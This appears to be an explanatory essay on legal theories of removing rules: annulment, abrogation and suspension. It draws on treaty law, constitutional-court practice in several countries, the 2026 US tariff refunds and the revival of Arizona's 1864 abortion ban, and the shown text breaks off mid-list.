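# Annulment, abrogation and suspension: three ways of removing a rule, and what each does to the effects it has already had

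## What are the three ways of removing a rule?

Legal systems have three main ways of taking a rule out of use. Annulment removes the rule and the legal effects it has already produced, as if it had never been valid. Abrogation, which English-speaking lawyers usually call repeal, removes the rule from a given date and normally leaves its earlier effects in place. Suspension keeps the rule in the system but temporarily stops it from producing effects. The same options exist outside the law, wherever one person gives another a standing instruction and later takes it back.

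Suppose an office manager tells an assistant on Monday to order lunch for the team every day and charge it to the company. The assistant does so through Wednesday. On Thursday morning the manager withdraws the instruction. She might explain that she never had authority to spend the money, so the orders should not have happened. She might say only that the lunches end today. Or she might put them on hold until the auditors leave next week.

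Under either of the first two messages, nobody orders lunch from Thursday on unless the manager gives a new instruction. The messages differ in their effect on the three days already past. If the instruction ended, the three charges are ordinary company spending. If it never counted, the charges have no basis, and someone must ask the café for a refund or find another person to pay. Putting the lunches on hold also leaves the three charges as company spending, but the assistant resumes ordering when the auditors leave, without a new instruction.

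In this example the manager is the principal, the person or organisation on whose instructions someone else acts. Her withdrawal of the instruction is a revocation, a neutral term that applies whatever happens to the instruction's past effects. Lawyers use Latin terms for the date from which a removal takes effect. A removal *ex tunc* takes effect from the beginning, a removal *ex nunc* from now on, and a removal *pro futuro* from a stated later date, as when the manager ends the lunches from the first of next month. Annulment normally takes effect *ex tunc*, and abrogation *ex nunc* or *pro futuro*.

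### Direct and dependent effects

A rule's direct effects are those it produces itself, and its dependent effects are those that follow from the direct ones. *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part 2008 study by Governatori and Rotolo on modelling legal change in logic, gives an example. In 2006 one rule classes anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people the right to live in a council house for free. For a woman who earns 4,000 euros, the status of "needy person" is a direct effect of the first rule, and her right to the house is a dependent effect because it follows from that status.

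In 2007 the legislature lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and adds a rule that makes needy people eligible for medical aid. If it also annuls the old income rule with effect from 2006, the woman loses both the status and the house. If it instead abrogates the old rule retroactively, the outcome is less clear. Jurists may argue that she keeps the house because she acquired it properly. They may also argue that her status must not carry over into 2007, because it would then entitle her to medical aid even though she does not meet the new threshold.

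So abrogation can also block past effects, which is why its definition needs the word "normally", and the date alone does not distinguish it from annulment. Governatori and Rotolo report that, according to jurists, an abrogation may block some past effects, but one that blocked all of them would be an annulment.

### Validity and efficacy

Suspension makes sense only if a rule can belong to a legal system without producing effects. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a rule's validity, which is its membership of a system of rules, from its efficacy, which is its capacity to produce effects, or to apply, during a certain period. A rule's periods of validity and efficacy often differ. A judge may still apply a repealed rule to events from before the repeal, even though the rule is no longer valid. When a government suspends a labour law during a pandemic,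 the law remains valid, but nobody can derive an obligation from it during the suspension.

Some logicians cut the time of a rule more finely. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, distinguish the time when a norm exists in the legal system, the time when it is in force, the time when it produces legal effects and the time at which those effects hold. They illustrate this with Italy's budget law for 2018:

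- Italy enacted the law on 23 December 2017.
- The law came into force on 1 January 2018.
- Paragraph 252 of its first article became applicable only on 1 January 2019.
- Under paragraph 629, certain tax effects covered cases from December 2017, before the law was in force at all.

The labels for these times vary more than the times themselves. Governatori and Rotolo call a norm "in force" when it is usable, "effective" when it actually produces its legal effects, and "applicable" when the conditions for applying it hold. Tamargo and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, treat producing effects and being applicable as the same thing. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that the European Legislation Identifier, an official standard for describing legislation in machine-readable form, has separate fields for the dates of entry into force and applicability.

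### One treaty, three endings

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, is an agreement about how states make, change and end treaties. It has separate articles on the consequences of invalidity (Article 69), termination (Article 70) and suspension (Article 72). Invalidity corresponds to annulment and termination to abrogation.

The grounds also differ. A treaty is invalid because something was wrong when the states concluded it, such as an error about an essential fact, fraud, the bribery of a negotiator or the threat of force. A treaty is usually terminated or suspended because of something that happens later, such as an agreement between the parties to stop, a serious breach by one of them, or the loss of something indispensable to the treaty. This partly explains why only invalidity disturbs the effects a treaty has already had. If a treaty was sound for years,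 the parties were entitled to what they received under it in those years.

An invented treaty between Northland and Southland allows Southland's engineers, from 1 January 2020, to cross the border, pump ten million cubic metres of water a year from an underground reservoir and pipe it home. Every January Southland pays 5 million euros for the previous year's water. By 31 December 2022 Southland has taken 30 million cubic metres and paid 10 million euros, and it will owe another 5 million in January.

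**Termination.** Suppose the two states agree to end the treaty on that day. Article 70 releases them from performing it further, so the pumping stops and Southland incurs no new charges. Termination does not affect the rights, obligations and legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty, so Southland keeps the water, Northland keeps the 10 million, and Southland must still pay for 2022.

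Opinions differed on the legal basis for rights that outlive a treaty, such as the right to that last debt. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, acknowledged this in its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which it completed in 1966 and which became the basis for the Convention. It decided that it could write the rule without settling the point. Some governments also wanted a rule on fair adjustment for cases where only one side had performed. The Commission did not object to the idea but left the matter to good faith, because it thought the right adjustment would depend too much on the circumstances.

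Article 70 is a default, and states can agree on something else. For example, under a 1962 convention on nuclear ships, liability for nuclear incidents involving ships licensed while the convention was in force continues for a certain period after it ends. The United Kingdom has a similar default for statutes. Under section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, a repeal does not affect the previous operation of the repealed enactment or anything duly done under it, unless a contrary intention appears. A repeal also does not by itself revive an earlier rule that was already out of force.

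**Suspension.** Suppose instead that an earthquake wrecks the pumping station on 31 December 2022 and that repairs will take eight months. A permanent loss of the station could justify termination, but under Article 61 a temporary one justifies only suspension. Article 72 releases both states from performing the treaty during those months and leaves their legal relations otherwise unchanged. Read literally, Article 72 also covers the January payment, so Southland could arguably postpone it until the suspension ends, though it would still owe the money.

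Article 72 also requires both states, while the suspension lasts, to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. The other two articles contain no comparable duty. Northland may leave the pumps idle, but it may not sell them for scrap or fill in the wells. The International Law Commission regarded this duty as implicit in the concept of suspension. Its 1966 draft prohibited only acts tending to make resumption impossible, while the final wording also covers lesser obstacles.

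**Invalidity.** Suppose that the pumps are working, but Northland learns in December 2022 that the survey it relied on had put the reservoir at ten times its true size. Under Article 48, a state may invoke an error about a fact that formed an essential basis of its consent, unless it contributed to the error or had reason to notice it. Northland notifies Southland, waits the required three months and meets no objection. The treaty is then void, and according to the Commission's commentary it is void from its conclusion, not merely from the day Northland raised the error. Southland's debt for 2022 therefore has no basis in the treaty.

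That leaves three years of conduct in reliance on the treaty. Reliance here means acting in justified trust that a rule, decision or instruction will stand. Article 69 deals with it in two ways. The first allows each state to require the other to restore, as far as possible between them, the position that would have existed without those acts. Lawyers call this restitution, whether it is made in kind or in money. Southland can therefore ask for its 10 million euros back. Northland can ask for 30 million cubic metres of water, but Southland's farmers have already spread it on their fields. Article 69 requires restoration only "as far as possible" and contains no method for pricing the water.

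The article also provides that acts a party performed in good faith before anyone invoked the invalidity do not become unlawful merely because the treaty was void. Southland's engineers worked in Northland for three years under a permission that never legally existed. Northland can have the exchange of water and money unwound, but it cannot accuse Southland of trespass on the ground of invalidity alone. So even under the strongest kind of removal, the treaty is only partly treated as if it had never been valid.

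If Southland had forged the survey, it could neither demand restoration nor rely on the rule on good faith, because Article 69 denies both to a party responsible for fraud, corruption or coercion. The rules are stricter still for treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule of international law from which states may not depart even by agreement. If the conflict existed from the start, Article 71 requires the parties to eliminate the consequences as far as possible, whether or not either of them asks. If the norm emerged only later, the treaty ends from that point and earlier rights stand, but the parties may keep them only so far as keeping them does not itself violate the new norm. This last case falls between abrogation and annulment, because the treaty does not become invalid retroactively but some of its earlier effects may have to end.

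### Different words for the same contrast

The vocabulary varies between countries, and even within a single field. French administrative law calls removal with effect for the future *abrogation* and retroactive removal *retrait*, as Revue générale du droit's *Sortie de vigueur des actes administratifs unilatéraux* (2020) explains. The International Law Commission once used "annulment" for the removal of a treaty that conflicts with a newly emerged peremptory norm, although that removal is not retroactive.

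The most confusing disagreement is between the logicians. Governatori and Rotolo classify removals by what happens to the norm's effects: annulment removes the norm and all its effects, while abrogation usually leaves the earlier effects in place. Maranhão and colleagues classify them by whether the rule loses validity or efficacy. In their usage, abrogation ends the validity of a whole statute, derogation ends the validity of particular rules, and "annulment" means only cancelling a rule's effects, which is a loss of efficacy. Such an annulment may apply from the rule's promulgation or only from the moment a court declares the defect, depending on how serious the defect is.

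The two schemes are nearly opposite on whether an abrogated or an annulled rule stays in the system. In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo represent an abrogated rule as one that stays in the system in a form that can no longer produce anything, and an annulled rule as one that is gone. For Maranhão and colleagues, an abrogated rule has left the system, while annulment cancels the effects of a rule that is still valid. The term "derogation" can also mislead, since Governatori and Rotolo use it for an exception, such as a regional rule that departs from a national one.

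| Source | Removal that reaches past effects | Removal that normally spares them |
|---|---|---|
| *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* | Invalidity | Termination |
| Revue générale du droit | *Retrait* | *Abrogation* |
| Governatori and Rotolo | Annulment | Abrogation |
| Maranhão and colleagues | Annulment, if ex tunc | Abrogation, derogation |

From here on, "annulment" means removing a rule along with its past effects, and "abrogation" means removing it from a given date onward, which normally leaves those effects in place. Governatori and Rotolo draw this basic contrast. "Validity" means membership, as it does for Maranhão and colleagues. "In force", "effective" and "applicable" have no common meaning across the literature, so each is used as in the source under discussion.

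### Two questions that a label leaves open

Once the water treaty is declared void, Northland and Southland still have to work out which of its past effects should fall and what to do about those that nobody can reverse. Under Article 69 the payments fall, but the engineers' work remains lawful. A court that strikes down a statute makes a similar choice when it sets the date from which the statute has no effect. Nobody can take back the water already in the fields, just as nobody can return the lunches the office has eaten. Southland could pay what the water was worth, but that would be a compensating action, a new act that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Both questions also arise when an authority takes back a permit that someone has already built on, and when a principal withdraws an instruction that an AI agent has already carried out.

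## When a court strikes down a law, from what date is it gone?

A law has often been in force for years before a court finds it unconstitutional, and people have paid taxes, lent money or gone to prison because of it. Two classical theories describe the law's status during those years. According to the declaratory theory, a law that conflicts with the constitution was void from the start and the court only declares this, so the law is removed ex tunc (from the outset). According to the constitutive theory, the law was valid until the court annulled it, so it is removed ex nunc (from the ruling onward). In practice, countries that start from one theory tend to adopt exceptions that bring them close to the other.

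### Void from the start, or valid until annulled

The best-known statement of the declaratory theory comes from *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), a dispute over railway bonds. In 1867 the Tennessee legislature created a board of commissioners for Shelby County, and the board issued bonds to pay for shares in a railway company. Tennessee's highest court later held that the statute creating the board violated the state constitution. Norton, a bondholder, sued the county for payment, arguing that the commissioners had at least been officers in fact, so the public could rely on what they did. The US Supreme Court answered that nobody can occupy, even in fact, an office that does not exist. It wrote that an unconstitutional act is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed", which left Norton's bonds worthless.

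The reasoning for treating an unconstitutional statute as void from the start goes back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). If the constitution ranks above statutes, a judge who finds the two in conflict must apply the constitution, and that conflict existed before the ruling. If a statute were binding until the ruling, a legislature could override the constitution for as long as nobody challenged the statute in court.

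Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who helped to draft his country's constitution of 1920, thought that this misdescribed what courts do. In his view, only the competent court's opinion on whether a statute is constitutional counts in law, and everyone must treat the statute as valid until that court decides. Kelsen therefore called such a statute annullable rather than null, because a second legal act is needed to remove it. He also objected that declaring a statute void from the start is a kind of retroactive legislation, since it changes the legal position of people who acted earlier. Defenders of the declaratory theory can reply that the ban on retroactive laws protects people from new burdens, whereas voidness usually lifts one. That reply works for a taxpayer, but not for a bondholder such as Norton, on whom voidness imposed a burden.

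Under Article 140 of the Austrian constitution, which follows Kelsen, an annulment takes effect at the end of the day on which the government publishes it, and the old law still applies to earlier events. Without exceptions, this rule would give nobody a reason to sue. A taxpayer could persuade the Constitutional Court that a tax was unconstitutional and still have to pay it, because her tax year came before the ruling. Since 1929 Austria has therefore made an exception for the case that prompted the review, so the annulled law no longer applies to it. The same exception covers other cases pending before the court when its hearing begins, and the court may extend it further.

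### One levy in four countries

Germany starts from the declaratory theory. Its Constitutional Court normally declares an unconstitutional law void, and the law then counts as void ex tunc. Section 79 of the Constitutional Court Act, however, limits what follows. Suppose the court strikes down a levy of 1,000 euros on shop signs, and take four shopkeepers:

- Anna received her assessment, paid it and let the deadline for an appeal pass. The assessment stands, and she gets nothing back.
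- Bernd also let the deadline pass, but he has not paid. His assessment stands too, but the state may no longer enforce it.
- Clara appealed in time, and her case is still open. The court hearing it must ignore the levy, so she owes nothing.
- Dieter has a final criminal conviction for evading the levy. He may have his case reopened.

One odd result is that Bernd does better than Anna, who obeyed the law. Section 79 leaves completed transactions in place and stops the state from using the void law to take anything more.

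The Czech Republic reaches the same result for Anna and Bernd, even though its annulments normally work ex nunc. Lavrysen and Vandaele explain this rule in *The Legal Consequences of Constitutional Court Decisions in Belgium*, a paper for a 2019 meeting of the Belgian, Czech and Latvian constitutional courts. Final decisions remain in place, but nobody may enforce the rights and duties that arise from them. Belgium, like Germany, annuls ex tunc, but it gives people a new chance to challenge even final decisions.

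| Country | Default | Anna (paid) | Bernd (has not paid) | Dieter (convicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ex tunc | No refund | State may not collect | May seek reopening |
| Belgium | Ex tunc | Six months to challenge | Six months to challenge | Six months to seek reopening |
| Czech Republic | Ex nunc | No refund | State may not collect | May seek reopening only if the state has not yet enforced the sentence |
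| Austria | Ex nunc | No refund | State may collect | Conviction normally stands |

What happens to Anna's money therefore depends less on the default than on whether her assessment is final and whether the country lets her reopen it. In Austria, Clara would benefit only if her case had prompted the review or if the court extended the benefit to her.

When Belgium's Constitutional Court strikes down a law, it cannot cancel the judgments and administrative decisions based on that law or award compensation. Affected people have six months from the ruling's publication to ask the civil, criminal or administrative courts to reopen those decisions. Someone who has suffered a loss can also sue the state, although Belgian lawyers disagree about whether passing an unconstitutional law is always a fault. Some would make it depend on whether the legislature could have foreseen the ruling. A law that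 brought back the death penalty, which the Belgian constitution expressly abolishes, would easily meet that test, but most constitutional provisions are vaguer.

The Belgian court can also decide that some or all of the annulled law's effects will stand. Lavrysen and Vandaele give figures for how often the question comes up:

- The court annuls something in about 40% of annulment cases, though usually only a small part of the contested law.
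- By then the annulled provision has typically applied for one and a half to two years.
- In about a quarter of its annulments, the court preserves the law's effects, either for a set period or without limit.

Together, the first and last figures imply that the court keeps the effects of the annulled provision in roughly one annulment case in ten. In June 2017, for example, it annulled the "Turteltaks", a tax on all electricity users in Flanders. It preserved the tax's effects for 2017 and earlier years because a very large number of people would otherwise have reclaimed their money.

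Türkiye has one of the strictest rules against retroactivity. Article 153 of its constitution provides that annulments do not apply retroactively, although a court that referred the question must follow the ruling if it arrives before that court's judgment is final. In the 1980s and 1990s the Turkish parliament passed favourable pension rules for its own members. The Constitutional Court annulled them, and parliament re-enacted much the same rules more than once. Each version produced effects until the court annulled it, and the annulment could not undo those effects, so parliament lost little by trying again.

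### Final judgments and final convictions

American courts did not keep to the strict rule in *Norton* for long. In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), another dispute about bonds, the Supreme Court said that a statute's existence before it is ruled invalid is a fact with consequences that courts cannot always ignore. The bondholders had not challenged the statute when they had the chance, so a final decree against them stood even though the Court had since held the statute unconstitutional.

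Twenty-five years later the Court went further and allowed purely prospective rulings. A Louisiana court had convicted Victor Linkletter of burglary in 1959 on evidence that police had seized without a warrant. In 1961 the Supreme Court barred state courts from using such evidence, but in *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965) it refused to apply that ruling to him because his conviction was already final. The Court reasoned that the bar was meant to deter unlawful police searches, and that releasing Linkletter could not deter a search that had already happened. The case involved a change in the Court's reading of the constitution, not an invalid statute, but the Court set out a general method. Judges would weigh the purpose of a new rule, the extent of reliance on the old one and the disruption that retroactivity would cause.

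Under this method, one defendant could benefit from a new rule while another, whose appeal was equally open, could not. The Court abandoned the method for open criminal cases in 1987 and for civil cases in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting those of its own, which the Court had held unlawful in a Michigan case in 1989. Virginia's courts refused to apply that ruling to earlier tax years. The Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply the rule in all cases still open on direct review, whatever the date of the events. It did not order a refund, and Virginia could still argue that its taxpayers had had a fair chance to contest the tax before paying. Since *Harper*, disputes over past effects have tended to concern remedies and finality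 rather than the date of invalidity.

Irish courts had to apply the same distinction to a man in prison. In May 2006 the Irish Supreme Court held that a 1935 offence of unlawful sexual intercourse with a girl under 15 was unconstitutional, because it allowed no defence of honest mistake about her age. In law, the offence had therefore not existed since the constitution took effect in 1937. A man known as Mr A was serving three years for that offence after pleading guilty to having sex with a 12-year-old. The High Court freed him, ruling that nobody can be held for a crime that does not exist.

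Three days later, in *A v Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* (2006), the Supreme Court sent him back to prison. It accepted that the statute was void but held that final convictions under a void statute stand except in exceptional circumstances. Mr A had never claimed to have mistaken the girl's age, so the missing defence had made no difference to him. The decision is easier to defend on those facts than as a general rule. A prisoner who had made an honest mistake would have been convicted because of the defect that made the statute void. He would still need to rely on the exception, whereas section 79 of the German law would allow him to seek a reopening as a matter of course. A reopening is not the same as release, because the court can examine the case again.

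### Rulings that take effect later

A court that fears the gap a law's removal would leave can annul the law pro futuro, from a later date. Austria's court can delay an annulment by up to 18 months and Türkiye's by up to a year. In 2018 the German court found that the property values used for land tax were decades out of date and violated the principle of equality. It declared the rules incompatible with the constitution instead of void, gave the legislature until the end of 2019 to replace them, and allowed the authorities to apply the old ones until the end of 2024 at the latest. Belgium's court may not set the legislature a deadline, but it can preserve a law's effects for a limited time, which has much the same result.

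English judges once rejected such delays by appealing to the declaratory theory. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court held that ministers had exceeded their powers when they froze the assets of terrorism suspects. The Treasury asked it to postpone the order quashing the freezes until Parliament could act. A majority refused, reasoning that the freezes had never had legal force, so a postponement would change nothing in law and would only mislead the banks holding the money. Parliament passed an emergency statute within days.

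The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 now gives judges in England and Wales that power. It covers decisions and regulations made by public bodies, but not Acts of Parliament, which the courts cannot quash. It provides for two kinds of order. Suppose that on 1 March a court finds a regulation setting a 200-pound licence fee unlawful:

- **A suspended quashing order** might take effect on 1 September. The regulation stays in force until then, which gives the minister time to replace it. When the order takes effect, it reaches back to the beginning unless the court has said otherwise, so people who have paid may still have a claim to a refund.
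- **A prospective-only quashing order** removes the regulation for the future and treats it as valid for the past. People who have already paid have no claim on the ground that it was unlawful.

A court can combine a suspended order with a prospective-only one. Suspension protects public administration for a few months, while a prospective-only order takes away a remedy that people would otherwise have. The Act requires judges to consider both the people who would benefit from the quashing and those who have relied on the unlawful measure. The government's original bill would have made these orders the normal choice in many cases, but Parliament removed that presumption.

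### Refunding the American tariffs

Early in 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that allows a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency. Most Canadian and Mexican goods faced a duty of 25%, most Chinese goods 10%, and goods from all trading partners at least 10%, and these rates changed often afterwards. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute remained in force, but because it had never given the president this power, the tariffs had lacked a legal basis since their first day.

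The majority opinion did not discuss refunds, as SCOTUSblog, a news site on the Court, pointed out. Justice Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the government might have to repay billions of dollars to importers who had already passed the cost on to others, and that the process was likely to be a "mess".

The refunds belong to the importers of record, the businesses or individuals legally responsible for paying the duty. More than 330,000 importers paid a total of 166 billion dollars, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*. Whether they get the money back depends largely on liquidation, the procedure in which the customs agency fixes the final duty on a shipment. An importer has 180 days to protest a liquidation before it becomes final.

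A hypothetical toy importer has paid 10,000 dollars in IEEPA duties on each of three shipments. Customs has not yet liquidated the first. It liquidated the second two months ago and the third a year ago. *CIT Orders Refunds of IEEPA Tariffs* (Alston & Bird, 2026) reports that on 4 March Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ordered customs to liquidate open shipments without the duties and to recalculate those whose liquidation was not yet final. Under that order, the importer recovers the 20,000 dollars it paid on the first two shipments.

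The duty on the third shipment has been much harder to recover. Judge Eaton amended his order to cover final liquidations as well, as Kelley Drye explains in *Court of International Trade Clarifies Broad IEEPA Tariff Refund Eligibility*, but Customs maintained that it needed further authorisation from the court to reopen them. In July the court gave that authorisation for importers who had sued, and Morgan Lewis, in *Reliquidation and Relief* (2026), expected the orders to benefit the plaintiffs in about 3,700 lawsuits. An importer who had not sued still had no clear way to recover the last 10,000 dollars.

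The government has appealed against the order for universal refunds. Its August brief, described in ABC News's *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026), relies on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricts orders benefiting people who are not parties to a case. The government argues that importers who want final liquidations reopened can bring their own suits before the deadline. The importers reply that the trade court can order refunds for everyone because its jurisdiction over trade law is nationwide, according to Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds*.

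By August customs had repaid more than 115 billion dollars, about 70% of the total. In October roughly 11.4 billion dollars remained in finally liquidated shipments, which customs would not refund without a court order naming the importer, according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *The IEEPA Tariff Refund Guide* (2026). On 8 October the trade court certified a class action, *Freestyle World, Inc. v. United States*, that could remove the need for separate suits. In November the importers' lawyers asked the court to order refunds for the whole class, and the government has until 9 December to respond. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that waiting for the outcome is risky, because the two-year limit for importers to file their own suits begins to expire for some of them in February 2027.

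Other importers are trying to avoid the same problem. After the February ruling, the administration imposed a temporary 10% tariff under a different statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The trade court held in May that this tariff too exceeded the president's authority, but it gave relief only to the parties, and the government appealed. On 2 December two companies filed a proposed class action over more than 31 billion dollars collected under the tariff, as James (2026) reports in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* They are asking the court to stop customs from finalising certain shipments while the case continues.

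### Who should bear the cost of an unlawful rule?

Equal treatment is a reason to remove a law ex tunc. Two importers who paid the same unlawful duty on the same day seem to have the same claim, whether or not one of them hired a lawyer. Barry Appleton, a law professor quoted by ABC News, thought the government had the better legal argument on universal refunds but objected to the result. "Refunding an unlawful tariff should not be a reward for litigating," he said, because a small company may not know it is owed money or that there is a deadline. Austria accepts this inequality to give someone a reason to sue, which justifies refunding the successful litigant but doesn't explain why everyone else should be refused a refund.

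Deterrence is another reason to make annulment retroactive. If a government can keep whatever it collected before the ruling, it loses little by imposing an unlawful tax, and the Turkish pensions show how a legislature can exploit such a rule. The argument is weaker when the legislature could not have known that it was breaking the constitution, but even then its good faith hardly gives it a better claim to the money than the people who paid.

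The main argument for removal ex nunc is certainty. People need to know that a closed case will stay closed, and reopening every decision made under an old law would leave a state little time for anything else. But it is hard to know when that danger is real. Lavrysen and Vandaele complain that governments asking the Belgian court to preserve a law's effects often refer to the trouble an annulment would cause without saying how many decisions or people it would affect. The Turteltaks ruling also implies, uncomfortably, that the more people an unlawful tax reaches, the stronger the case for letting the state keep the proceeds. The tariff refunds suggest that scale alone is a poor reason to preserve a law's effects. American customs repaid most of the money within about six months of the ruling, although small importers struggled with technical errors and paperwork.

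Reliance is a stronger argument for some people than for others. Norton bought bonds from what looked like a public authority and had no part in its unlawful creation. A government that wants to keep an unlawful tax is relying on its own mistake. The case for a full refund is less clear when those who paid the tax have already recovered part of it from their customers. According to James, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. Refunds go to importers, who have no general duty to share them with shoppers. Full repayment can therefore leave some importers better off than if the tariff had never existed, while their customers remain out of pocket.

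Retroactive rulings on public benefits raise a further problem, because a court that restores past payments is also deciding how to spend public money. In 2015 Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, found pension cuts from the country's debt crisis unconstitutional. It gave the ruling effect only from its publication, except for pensioners who had already challenged the cuts. Other pensioners could not use the ruling to recover what they had lost before then, even though they had the same pensions and the same cuts.

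## What does suspension do, and does an earlier rule come back?

Suppose a city charges every restaurant a hygiene fee of 100 euros on the first of each month. In March the council suspends the fee from 1 April to 30 June. The fee remains part of the city's law, but restaurants do not owe it for those three months. On 1 July it applies again without a new vote.

A restaurant that never paid its March fee still owes it, because that debt arose before the suspension began. It owes nothing for April, May and June. The council could instead have adopted a moratorium, which only postpones payment. The fees would still have accrued, and each restaurant would have owed an extra 300 euros at the end. People call both measures suspensions, so the wording must make clear whether duties never arise or are only postponed, as with Southland's January payment under the water treaty.

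Some duties depend on a continuing situation rather than a date. German company directors must normally file for insolvency within weeks of the company becoming unable to pay its debts. In March 2020 the German parliament suspended that duty until 30 September for companies that the pandemic had made insolvent. A director of such a company did not have to file in May, but she had to file in October if it still could not pay its debts.

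### Who can suspend a rule?

A legislature can suspend its own laws, but an executive normally needs the legislature's permission. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent, after James II had done so. Legislatures sometimes delegate the power. The US tariff act of 1890 admitted sugar, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, and required the president to suspend that exemption for countries that imposed unreasonable duties on American goods. The Supreme Court upheld the provision in *Field v. Clark* (1892) because Congress had fixed in advance both the condition for a suspension and the duties that would then apply.

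Some courts can suspend a rule by interim order until they have decided the case. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's Court of Justice may suspend the application of an EU act that someone has challenged. An English suspended quashing order postpones the removal of a rule without suspending the rule itself.

Suspension resembles expiry while it lasts. If the council had adopted the hygiene fee only until 31 March, restaurants would also have owed nothing in April. Unlike an expired fee, however, a suspended fee returns on 1 July if nobody acts.

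Unlike a suspended rule, a rule that officials merely fail to enforce still creates duties. If the mayor tells his staff to stop collecting the fee, restaurants continue to owe it, and the next mayor can bill them for it. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the US Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a restaurant that had refused to serve Black customers. The anti-discrimination ordinances dated from the 1870s and the authorities had ignored them for decades, but the Court held that this had not repealed them.

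### Does an injunction remove a statute?

When an American court finds a statute unconstitutional, it often issues an injunction forbidding named officials to enforce it. Jonathan Mitchell (2018) argues in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* that lawyers and journalists are mistaken when they say the court has "struck down" the law. In his view, federal judges may decline to apply a statute and may stop officials from enforcing it, but they cannot repeal it, so it remains law until the legislature removes it.

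In Mitchell's view, an injunction stops officials from enforcing a statute but does not suspend the statute itself. Like a president's order not to enforce a law, it protects people only while it lasts. If a higher court reverses the ruling, or a later court reads the constitution differently, officials can have the injunction lifted. They can then prosecute people who break the statute in future, as well as people who broke it while the injunction was in place.

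In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held the federal ban on corporate spending to influence elections unconstitutional, but Congress left the ban in the statute book. Suppose a company pays for a campaign advertisement in 2026 and the Court overrules *Citizens United* in 2029. By Mitchell's reasoning, the company committed a crime in 2026. Prosecutors could charge it until 2031, because most federal crimes have a five-year time limit. Mitchell adds that a government could discourage such spending today by announcing that it will prosecute if the ruling is overruled.

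The declaratory theory behind *Norton v. Shelby County* leads to much the same result, although that result seems to contradict *Norton* itself, in which the Court treated the unconstitutional statute as if it had never been passed. Under the theory, if a court later decides that it was wrong to hold a statute unconstitutional, its mistaken declaration changed nothing, so the statute was valid all along.

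Fair notice is the best reason not to punish the company. The statute book made the advertisement a crime, but the country's highest court had held that the company had a constitutional right to run it. A company that follows the court has done as much as anyone can to find out the law. A federal appeals court made a similar point in 1943, when it refused to expect a layman to know more law than the judge. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice Marshall wanted courts to read a preliminary injunction as permanently protecting anything people did under it, unless it stated otherwise. Justice Stevens disagreed because he thought no federal judge could excuse people from a valid law.

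Mitchell answers that the company did have notice of the statute and knew that courts sometimes overrule themselves. He accepts that some defendants would escape, because the time limit may have run out or because some states excuse people who relied on a ruling. Louisiana, for example, protects reliance on a final judgment of a highest court but not on a trial court's order. The Supreme Court has also blocked criminal punishment based on an unforeseeable new reading of a statute. Legislatures can remove some of these defences in advance. The Texas Heartbeat Act of 2021, which Mitchell helped to design, does this by barring people sued under it from relying on a court decision that a later court has overruled.

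The comparison with a president is the weak point in this answer, because an official who declines to prosecute usually makes no ruling on anyone's rights, whereas people are supposed to organise their affairs around what the highest court decides. People have much better grounds for relying on a Supreme Court precedent that has lasted for decades than on a trial judge's preliminary injunction, which is openly provisional and which the government may appeal within days.

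A court can respect fair notice and still accept that the statute remained law. It can let officials enforce the statute from now on but refuse to punish what people did while it was blocked. In a 1993 article, William Treanor and Gene Sperling went further, arguing that courts should sometimes keep blocking such a statute even for the future, partly because today's voters may not want it. Mitchell replies that judges have no legal basis for blocking it once the constitutional objection has gone.

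### Two abortion bans older than *Roe*

*Roe v. Wade* (1973) recognised a constitutional right to abortion and made many older state bans unenforceable. When the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, some of those bans were still on the statute books.

Arizona's ban dated from 1864 and allowed an abortion only to save the woman's life. A state court enjoined it in 1973, but in 1977 the legislature moved it within the code and kept its operative wording. In March 2022, while *Dobbs* was pending, the state also banned abortions after 15 weeks. The new act contained a savings clause, which protects an existing rule or liability from the side effects of a new law. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Oral Argument Case Summary* (2023), the clause stated that the act was not meant to repeal the old ban or legalise unlawful abortions.

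In *Planned Parenthood Ariz., Inc. v. Mayes* (2024), the Arizona Supreme Court held by four votes to two that the 1864 ban was "now enforceable". The majority reasoned that the 15-week law had created no right to an abortion before that point. It had only taken account of *Roe*, so once *Roe* was gone nothing stood in the way of the older ban. The ban's status then changed several times within months:

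- On 9 April 2024, the day of the ruling, the court delayed enforcement for 14 days so that the parties could decide whether to pursue other constitutional objections.
- On 2 May the governor signed a repeal, which could take effect only 91 days after the legislature adjourned.
- On 13 May the Arizona Supreme Court stayed enforcement until 12 August, to give the attorney general time to consider an appeal. It refused a separate request to wait until the repeal took effect.
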